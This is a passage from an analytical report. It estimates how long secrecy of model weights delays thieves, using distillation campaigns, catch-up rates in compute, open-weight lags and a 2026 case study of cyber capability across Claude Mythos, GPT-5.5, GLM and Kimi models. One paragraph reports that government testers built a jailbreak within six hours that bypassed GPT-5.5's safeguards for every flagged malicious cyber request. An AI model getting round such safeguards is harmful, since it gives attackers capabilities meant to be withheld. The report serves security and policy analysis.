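The numbers can at least be used to judge whether the campaigns were big enough to matter. According to Lambert, datasets for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training where a model imitates worked examples, have contained on the order of a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would fill only a fraction of such a dataset, while Alibaba's 28.8 million would fill almost 29. But one programming task can take dozens of exchanges. At 30 exchanges per task, Alibaba's total would cover about a million tasks, enough for one large dataset. By this measure, the evidence of heavy use of Claude is much stronger for Alibaba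 and MiniMax than for DeepSeek, the company that OpenAI's letter was about. DeepSeek may have taken more from other developers' models, which Anthropic wouldn't see.

These datasets are small compared with the text used in the main training run. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be 57.6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5-72B. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, those answers would cost about $2.3 million, not counting the prompts. The answers could still help a lot, because a small amount of good data late in training can change a model substantially.

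The low price does affect the cost of matching a model. The agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). DeepSeek probably paid a modest amount for the answers. But predicting what happens after access to the leader's outputs closes requires estimating what DeepSeek would have to pay for equally good data from somewhere else.

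Release dates also limit how much some of the alleged copying could have helped. The agencies list Claude Fable 5 among the models whose outputs Moonshot trained on, but it came out about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's outputs only near the end of K3's development. It could have used older American models for much longer.

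### How much the answers help

Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training on a larger model's explanations, a form of distillation, gives a tenfold gain. At a catch-up rate of 10, that equals a year of catching up. But the estimate compares a student model that had those explanations with one that didn't. A company that lost access to the best American models would look for a substitute, so it would lose only the difference in gain between the two sources.

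Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, expects the substitutes for distilled data to be good. He works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils. He thinks Chinese developers distil mainly because it is vastly cheaper and less trouble than hiring people to write examples, and that China has plenty of experts who could supply data of similar quality. He also argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a "cold start", a set of examples to imitate before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage he credits with the real leaps in capability. In that stage, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

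Lambert also thinks distillation is used mainly in the early stages, where it gives a model its first reasoning patterns. He thinks this explains why some Chinese models produce text identifying themselves as Claude. These outputs are good evidence that the training data included text from Claude, but they don't show how much that text improved the models.

Beren's argument probably understates the teacher's role. A model that never solves a task gets nothing to reinforce, so a good cold start may determine how much it gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that some distillers used Claude to create tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers. If so, American models helped with the stage that Beren considers decisive as well as with the preparation for it.

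The White House has taken a more modest view than Anthropic of what distillation achieves. In April 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign developers who distil American models can't replicate their full capabilities but can sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation could still explain much of the catching up, because an imperfect copy of the newest model may be enough to equal the one that led seven months ago.

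Followers also learn from leaders without using their outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that OpenAI and Google, which have the most computing power, developed many of the field's most notable innovations, including reasoning models. Once a leader has shown that an idea works, others can reproduce it from papers or hire people who know how it was done, even if the leader closes access to its models.

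*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an opinion piece from Interconnected, predicts that distillers would suffer only a temporary setback if American companies permanently shut them out. It says independent developers would be hurt most, because large technology companies have their own data. This matters for the free-match date because Moonshot is a start-up. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, expects a more lasting effect, because a distilled model also gives its developer a better starting point for the next one.

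### If access closed

The two predictions imply different costs after access closes. If distillation saves followers a fixed factor, their cost rises once and then falls as fast as before. If distillation accounts for part of the yearly improvement, their cost falls more slowly from then on. The table shows both cases for a model that costs $100 million to match on the day access closes, ignoring hardware prices. The assumed saving in the first case is threefold. In the second, distillation is assumed to provide half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, so the yearly improvement drops from a factor of 10 to √10, or about 3.2.

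| Case | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Access stays open | $10 million | $1 million |
| Followers lose a threefold saving once | $30 million | $3 million |
| Followers lose half of the yearly improvement | $32 million | $10 million |

The fixed loss delays a follower by just under six months (log 3 / log 10 ≈ 0.48 years). The slower decline delays it by a year when the cost reaches $10 million, and by more after that. After one year the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart, so nobody could tell from a fall in the measured catch-up rate soon after access closed whether the setback was temporary.

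The evidence fits a fixed loss somewhat better than a slower decline in costs, because followers have other sources of data and can still copy ideas. The threefold saving is a judgement, not a measurement. It is half of Davidson and colleagues' tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale, to allow for substitutes for the leader's outputs. Six months is therefore a reasonable allowance for a follower that loses access to those outputs. The slower decline is a realistic pessimistic case for followers, and the earlier advice to test every conclusion at a catch-up rate of 3 already covers it.

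Losing access to the leader's outputs would hurt some followers more than others. A small developer could still download Kimi K3 and train on its outputs, but Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, would have no stronger open model to learn from. Closing access would therefore delay the first free model that matches the leader's more than it would slow the fall in cost for the many developers who come later.

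When the leaders close access also matters. Followers keep the answers they have already collected, so cutting them off tomorrow does little to slow their progress towards a model that has been on sale for months. An unreleased model has produced no answers to collect, so followers have to match it using weaker teachers and their own research. The six-month allowance therefore applies to it from the start until the developer puts it on sale. A thief who took its weights would have a teacher that no other outsider could use, and publishing them would give every follower the same teacher.

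## Working out how much time secrecy buys

Keeping a model's weights secret delays someone who would otherwise have stolen them. The delay lasts until that person can afford to train an equal model or can download one that somebody has released, whichever comes first.

The catch-up rate gives the wait for training. Suppose the developer used C operations to train its model and the would-be thief can afford B. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of g every year, then after T years it has fallen to C / g^T. The thief can afford the training run once this equals B:

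C / g^T = B

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If L is the wait for a free model that is just as good, then

time bought = the smaller of T and L

This applies to a thief who could have taken the weights on release day. If the break-in would have taken three months anyway, secrecy buys three months less.

Training a frontier model with 5 × 10^26 operations costs roughly $1 billion if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. The table shows T in years for three smaller budgets, priced the same way.

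| Budget in operations | Rough price | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $21 million | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10^24 | $2.1 million | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10^23 | $210,000 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Cutting a thief's budget tenfold adds ln 10 / ln g years to the wait, where g is the annual catch-up rate. That is 2.1 years at a rate of 3, one year at 10 (the working rate) and about seven months at 60 (MIRI's headline figure, rounded).

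### When a free model comes first

The shortest wait in the table is just under a year, but open-weight models catch up sooner. Epoch AI put their average lag in early 2026 at four months, so on that figure secrecy gains four months in every cell. A better measure for a theft is the time from release day until a free model fully equals the stolen one. That takes seven to eight months, which is still shorter than every wait in the table.

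While good open-weight models keep coming, then, it hardly matters whether the catch-up rate is 3 or 60, or whether the thief has $200,000 or $20 million. Training is the faster route only for an actor with a budget above

C / g^L

With a rate of 10 and a lag of 7.6 months, that is about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, nearly a quarter of what the developer used. With the four-month lag, it is nearly half. Very few organisations could afford either amount.

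The same formula gives a rough check on the catch-up rate, because open-weight developers are followers too. If they match the leaders after 7.6 months using a quarter of the compute, the implied rate is about 9 a year. If they use a tenth of the compute, it is 38. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so the check is inconclusive, but a rate of 3 would be hard to reconcile with so short a lag unless the followers used about half as much compute as the leaders.

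### If the free models stop coming

The lag depends on a handful of companies continuing to give away their best models, and most of the important ones are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exports of 14 of them would be banned and exports of the other 26 would require a licence. The rules are not yet final, but exporters have had to register transfers of any of the 40 since the day the proposal was announced.

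The draft covers models that meet technical thresholds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists these as training compute of 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters, and a world top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The ranking test could matter most for the free-match date, since a model good enough to equal a recent leader may well be in the top ten, however little its developer spent on training. The commerce ministry says the controls wouldn't cover access over the internet, so foreign users could still query such a model but couldn't download it and train away its refusals.

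It is too early to assume that Beijing will cut off the supply of open models. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't doing so now but is making clear that it can. ChinaTalk says it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, and sees the registration scheme as a way to collect data before deciding what to license. But developers are already changing what they release. Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, and Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it.

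If open releases stopped, the waits in the table would apply. At a catch-up rate of 10, secrecy would delay someone with the $21 million budget by 1.7 years instead of seven or eight months, and someone with the $210,000 budget by 3.7 years. The actual waits would be somewhat shorter, because the models already released would remain available. A thief could start from Kimi K3 and improve it, which should take less compute than starting from nothing.

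Withholding one dangerous skill has a smaller effect than ending releases. Suppose an open-weight developer matches the stolen model in everything else after L years, and putting the missing skill back takes a fraction f of the original training compute. If fC is more than the actor can afford, then

wait = L + ln(fC/B) / ln(g)

Suppose f is 1%, an invented figure, so that the repair takes 5 × 10^24 operations. An actor with a budget of 10^25 operations can do it at once, and gains only the usual seven or eight months from stealing the weights. One with 10^24 waits about 16 months in total, compared with 2.7 years to train the whole model, and one with 10^23 waits 2.3 years. The true value of f depends on how the developer removed the skill. If the developer only trained the model to refuse, f is close to zero and withholding the skill causes almost no delay. If the developer kept the relevant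 material out of the training data, f could be much larger, and the actor would also have to find that material.

### What the formula leaves out

A constant rate is the least realistic assumption, because the cost of matching a model probably falls fastest in the first year or two. If the cost falls tenfold a year for two years and threefold a year after that, the wait for the $210,000 budget rises from 3.7 years to 5.6, while the wait for the $21 million budget doesn't change. Methods that need scale also lengthen the wait for small budgets, because they save least on small runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gains from algorithms alone, in the experiments comparing transformers with older designs, at 2.2 times a year at 10^23 operations. At that rate the smallest budget would take more than ten years to catch up. Better data should shorten this a lot,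 but the bottom row of the table is still the least reliable.

Growing budgets shorten the wait. If the thief's compute grows by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes

T = ln(C/B) / (ln g + ln h)

An actor that starts with 10^25 operations and triples its compute every year catches up in 1.2 years instead of 1.7 at a catch-up rate of 10, and in 1.8 years instead of 3.6 at a rate of 3. Cheaper chips also count as compute growth, since a fixed dollar budget buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before.

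The formula gives the date when the actor can afford the compute, but the model arrives later because the actor also needs skilled engineers, good data and months to train it. A company that already trains large models has most of this, but a small group may never get it, so for a small group T is best read as the earliest possible date.

### Whether the two changes pull against each other

A stolen model loses its advantage as better models pass it and as falling costs let weaker actors match it. Those falling costs also make the capability more widespread, but they still make any single theft matter less.

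Suppose someone steals the world's best model when the best free model is 8 points behind it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the top score and the top free score each rise by 14 points a year. The stolen copy's position then changes as follows:

| Months since the theft | Distance behind the best model | Position against the best free model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 points ahead |
| 3 | 3.5 points | 4.5 points ahead |
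| 6 | 7 points | 1 point ahead |
| 7 | 8 points | equal |
| 12 | 14 points | 6 points behind |

The two columns change together only because leaders and followers are assumed to improve equally fast. If the leaders stalled, the copy would remain among the best models, but the free models would still catch up with it after seven months. If the open-weight developers stopped publishing, the copy would fall behind the frontier just as fast but would remain better than anything the public could download.

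The effects oppose each other when the concern is the total danger from a capability rather than the contribution of one theft. Cheaper matching gives more people the capability every year. Advances at the frontier may reduce what those people can do with it, if defenders use the better models well. A government could therefore conclude that a particular leak no longer mattered even though the danger from that capability was higher than ever.

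### A competitor, a rival state and a small group

The balance differs between thieves because they have different budgets and goals. The budgets in this table are invented. The calculations use the same frontier model and a central catch-up rate of 10, and they assume that a free model matches the frontier model after 7.6 months.

| Actor | Budget in operations | Wait to train an equal model | Wait at rates of 20 and 3 | Time bought while free models keep coming |
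|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial competitor | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.6 months | 2.8 and 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Rival state | 10^26 | 8.4 months | 6.4 and 17.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Small group | 10^23 | 3.7 years | 2.8 and 7.8 years | 7.6 months |

For the competitor, the copy loses value mainly through ageing. The competitor could train an equal model within months, but a new leader typically stays on top for only about seven weeks, so the copy stops being the best product before the competitor could have built its own. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calls rewards of this kind positional, meaning that they depend on rank, and gives the extreme case of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The competitor keeps the money it saved on training, but would find it hard to use openly without revealing the theft.

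If a rival state wants to match the leading developers, the copy's ageing is again the main factor, and the state would have to keep stealing to keep up. If it uses the copy to speed up its own AI research, it may keep a gain of two to five months of progress after the copy is out of date. If it wants one particular ability for its intelligence service or weapons programme, the copy's value depends on how soon the state could have had that ability without it.

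Chip restrictions lengthen B, the time the state needs to train an equal model. Cutting the state's compute threefold adds ln 3 / ln 10 years, or nearly six months, bringing B to about 14 months. But the time secrecy buys stays at 7.6 months, because the state can still download the free model. Chip controls and secrecy reinforce each other only for capabilities that no free model has.

For the small group, how long a theft matters depends almost entirely on cheaper matching and free releases. The group needs only a model that passes a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include reliably reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a chemical or biological weapon. It will be years before the group can afford to train such a model, so the theft matters until an open-weight model crosses the same threshold. In 2026 AISI, the British government's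 AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, close to the general figure. A skill that open developers withhold could take years longer to reach the group.

Some harmful uses have no threshold. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can reach, the speed of exploitation and the ability to adapt to active defenders. A criminal group competing with defenders on these terms is more like the commercial competitor, and its copy will lose value as the defenders get better models. How long the copy stays valuable therefore depends heavily on whether the group needs to succeed once or repeatedly.

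### Reinvestment against convergence

All of this assumes that the best models will keep improving on the stolen copy. Researchers disagree about whether they will do so in ways that matter.

One side builds on the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, and expects leaders to stay ahead by reinvesting what they save through better methods. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, when many commentators expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, Epoch AI argued in a newsletter essay that better methods raise the return on a large training run and so encourage developers to do larger ones. As evidence, Epoch noted that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid efficiency gains. This shows that spending can grow while efficiency improves, but not that efficiency caused the growth.

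According to the essay, distillation mostly helps followers reach what already exists, but several of the methods in DeepSeek-V3 should also work in much larger training runs, so leaders can copy them and pull ahead. The author accepts that reinvestment could end. Spending on computers in the United States grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy as the market became saturated. The author expects AI to avoid this if it can replace human labour on a large scale.

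The other side argues that the extra spending will buy less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose investment grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. They measure performance by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, which falls with compute C according to an established scaling law:

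loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. The rest shrinks more and more slowly, so the leader's head start in compute eventually buys very little. Writing A for 1070, α for 0.155 and C₀ for the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, the gap after t years is

gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) and the leader's 14-fold (3.9 × 3.6). The table gives the gap with C₀ = 10^20, as in the paper.

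| Years | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, it peaks after about ten years. The last row can't happen, since the leader would be spending about as much as the whole world economy produces in a year. This limit wouldn't preserve the leader's advantage, which would shrink faster if its spending stopped growing. On this account, convergence takes a decade or more, while a stolen model stays useful for only months.

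The equations also have a consequence for secrecy that is easy to miss. The meek developer reaches the leader's level at year t only after a further

t × ln 3.57 / ln 3.92 ≈ 0.93t years

where the growth rates carry an extra digit. Ten years in, it is more than nine years behind, although the gap in loss is less than half its peak. So convergence wouldn't make the time bought any shorter against someone on a fixed budget who has to train their own model. It would make that time less valuable, because the stolen model would be only slightly better than what the thief could already build.

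The evidence for convergence is mixed so far. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they used model size as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they call those data inconclusive. The second comparison is more relevant to a thief deciding whether to steal a model or train one, because the first is about people who buy access.

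*AI* (2026), the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the paper for general readers, suggests that the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived. The open-weight gap gives little support for this, because it was no smaller on Epoch's index in early 2026 than in the years before. But open-weight developers have been raising their budgets, so the gap isn't a clear test of what happens to a developer that doesn't.

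Gundlach and colleagues' model describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for AI models trained on their own output. Much recent progress has come from those methods. They also accept that in competitive games, a player whose compute keeps growing exponentially might keep extending its lead.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

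Three of the authors of the "meek models" paper returned to the question in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. There, Fogelson and colleagues show that the answer depends on how one measures performance. Let P(C) be a measure that never falls as compute rises. They call it meek if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

and mighty if the gap doesn't close. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up near the limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow (the proof also requires its growth to be well behaved). If performance rises in a straight line with log C, the gap widens by the same amount every year. Epoch's index seems to behave roughly like this, so a leader with faster-growing compute could pull away on it indefinitely.

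Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on a closely related one. Suppose a leader's model completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time and a follower's 95%. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing a job of n steps is the success rate per step to the power of n. The longest job that a model finishes half the time therefore has ln 0.5 / ln(success rate) steps, which is about 69 for the leader and 14 for the follower. If both models then cut their errors tenfold, the gap in success rate per step shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.4, but the gap in job length grows from about 55 steps to about 555.

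| | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step, before | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| Success per step, after | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 points |
| Longest job at 50% success, before | 69 steps | 14 steps | 55 steps |
| Longest job at 50% success, after | 693 steps | 138 steps | 555 steps |

Someone who needs one short task done will soon find the two models interchangeable, but someone who wants to hand over whole projects will find the leader's model further ahead than before. The same has already happened in chess, where a program on a cheap phone now beats the world champion. People who only want to beat humans gain nothing from a stronger program, but the strongest programs continue to improve against one another.

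Fogelson and colleagues expect frontier-level ability to spread widely in some fields and stay concentrated in others. That seems right, and it means each side of the dispute is partly correct. The reinvestment argument is the better guide for a company or state that wants to stay ahead on long, open-ended work. The convergence argument is stronger for a fixed task, including a dangerous one, but weaker as a forecast for the next few years, because even on measures that eventually converge, the gap can grow before it closes.

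### What a performance ceiling does

A ceiling is a point beyond which more compute hardly improves results. Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings from practical ones. At a technical ceiling, the model has learned everything it can about the task from its data. They cite researchers who found this only in a simplified experiment and judged most applications to be far from it. Practical ceilings are more common. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a voice control system that recognises a fixed set of commands doesn't benefit from learning rarer words.

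Once the leader's model reaches a ceiling, users notice no further improvement, so a stolen copy of it never goes out of date. The theft still loses its importance because the cost of matching the model keeps falling. C in the formula is now fixed at the compute needed to reach the ceiling, and everyone else gets closer to affording that compute every year.

For a commercial competitor, this removes the main weakness of a stolen model, but also much of the reward. Once several companies offer equally good models, customers choose by price and convenience. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders may still keep their customers through economies of scale or by building the model into products people already use. Stealing the weights gives a thief neither of these advantages. Where only rank matters, a leader just below the ceiling may keep winning with a tiny advantage.

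A state that stole a model at the ceiling would have lasting parity in that field without stealing again. Secrecy would then delay parity, perhaps by the 7.6 months in the example, but couldn't prevent it. Fogelson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about chip export controls, which act as a delay when performance has an upper limit, provided the restricted country's methods and hardware keep improving.

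The small group gains nothing extra, since it only needed to pass a threshold. Its victims may be worse off, because defenders can no longer count on having a much better model than the attacker. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could still help defend the victims by running far more copies of their models than a small group can.

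## Checking the estimate against cyber capability in 2026

Based on the figures so far, a free model should match a leading closed one seven to eight months after the closed one's release. Claude Mythos Preview can be used to check this estimate. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 as its most capable at cybersecurity and gave access only to a few major technology companies, through Project Glasswing. Ordinary customers couldn't download the model or pay to use it, so the date they got something as good shows roughly how long restricting access delayed them. This case can test only the wait for a free model, not how soon a small group could have trained its own.

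### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tests models' hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

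Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a third of such comparisons, so the difference alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the later version also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed, so the improvement was probably real.

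The range was easier than a real company's network because AISI had built a route through it, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say how it would do against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first Mythos checkpoint. The Decoder pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT, while Mythos stayed restricted. OpenAI had added safeguards against malicious use, but in six hours AISI's testers developed a jailbreak that bypassed them for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. For an attacker who could jailbreak GPT-5.5, restricting Mythos may have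 delayed access to the first checkpoint's level of skill by only a few weeks.

### Whether the skill was overstated

Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' cyber capabilities, since GPT-5.5 seemed just as good and GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a specialised version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos that Glasswing's members received was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

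The sceptics had often compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier checkpoint, which really was close to it. Many of the first benchmarks were also so easy that the two models both scored near the maximum, which hid any difference between them.

The seven-month lead mostly reflects exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos found just one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery lay mainly in raising fewer false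 alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

### Open-weight models on the same tests

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. AISI chose them as candidates for the best open model at hacking at the time of their release. It tested them on The Last Ones and on 70 shorter tasks, with five attempts at each short task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The short tasks range from those a data analyst could do to those that require ten years' experience in security, though only eight are in the hardest group. For each open model, AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

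| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | none; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. This summary fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag of V4-Pro. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier even when new. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges and many short tasks. An attacker who wants a model to work alone would care more about the range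 results.

CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 separately and got the same result as AISI did on its short tasks. It found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December. So the lag was about four months in cybersecurity and about six months overall.

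AISI's lag, like Epoch's general figure, understates how long it takes for a free model to match a typical closed one. This explains some of the difference between AISI's 4 to 7 months and the 7.6 months in the worked calculation.

The open models were also cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, a 45-fold fall in five months. AISI ran the open models through other companies' servers, so real costs may differ, and the comparison leaves out harder tasks that either model sometimes failed.

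AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also said the results don't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had just made, because GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had only matched closed models from before that jump. AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

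### Claims that open models had caught up

Within days of GLM-5.2's release in June, some people said it rivalled Mythos. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Semgrep and Graphistry, had found it on a par with leading American models. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives more modest detailed results. On Semgrep's test of finding one common type of flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, compared with 37% for one Claude-based tool and 53% to 61% for Semgrep's own purpose-built system. On Graphistry's test, it solved 28 of 59 problems, while Claude Opus running in Graphistry's own software solved 35. These tests covered only some of the skills that made Mythos unusual, and the software around the model affected the scores as much as the model did.

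Kimi K3 had a better claim. In their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, one completion isn't reliably different from the three by the first Mythos checkpoint. The other results separate the models more clearly:

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
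| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Best American models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The most serious outcome is being able to run any code on the target. The best models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On the range, K3 was about level overall with Opus 4.6, which was five to six months old when Moonshot posted K3's weights. That agrees with AISI's July estimate and leaves K3 well short of Mythos.

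Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that on ExploitBench it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Both results are Z.ai's own. The CyberGym result is also weak evidence because Epoch AI had suspected two months earlier that the benchmark was essentially saturated, meaning that strong models could no longer do much better on it. The ExploitBench result matters more because Kimi K3 had done so poorly on that test.

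GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The public could download GLM-5.2 from June, so a well-equipped group could have started the same kind of training then. A free model's score on its release day therefore understates what people may soon be able to do with it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety tests with selected security partners, then released them for anyone to use.

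### The observed interval

The answer depends on what counts as matching Mythos. These are the main candidates, counted from 7 April:

| Event | Date | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model on public sale equals the first Mythos checkpoint (GPT-5.5) | April | less than 1 |
| An open-weight model finishes The Last Ones once (Kimi K3) | 27 July | 3.6 |
| An open-weight model arguably equals Mythos (GLM-5.3) | around the end of August | about 4.7 |

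The worked calculation gave 7.6 months, which would have put the free-match date at about 24 November. If GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos, that forecast was almost three months too late. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and generally favours open models, thinks it did "by all measures". The institutes' tests described above came before GLM-5.3, so they can't show whether he is right. In October, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months, which suggests the best open models were then roughly level with the frontier of March or April. The real interval therefore seems to have been about five to seven months. The forecast was somewhat too long, but much closer than a forecast in years would have been.

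Mythos was seven months ahead of the cyber trend, but adding time for that lead would have made the forecast less accurate. If open models had stayed on the trend with a lag of 4 to 7 months, they would have reached Mythos's level 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. Instead, they seem to have made a similar jump.

One possible reason is that followers could learn from other strong models while access to Mythos was restricted. Axios reported that Graphistry's researchers suggested GLM-5.2 might be an unauthorised distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both of which were on sale. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, and the suggestion is unproven. But it shows why the six-month allowance for losing access to the leader's outputs may not apply when only one of several similar models is restricted.

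This is one case, and Chinese developers were deliberately training their models in cyber skills. It supports using five to seven months for cyber in 2026, but it doesn't justify shortening the estimate for biology, where open developers may behave quite differently.

### What defenders did with the time

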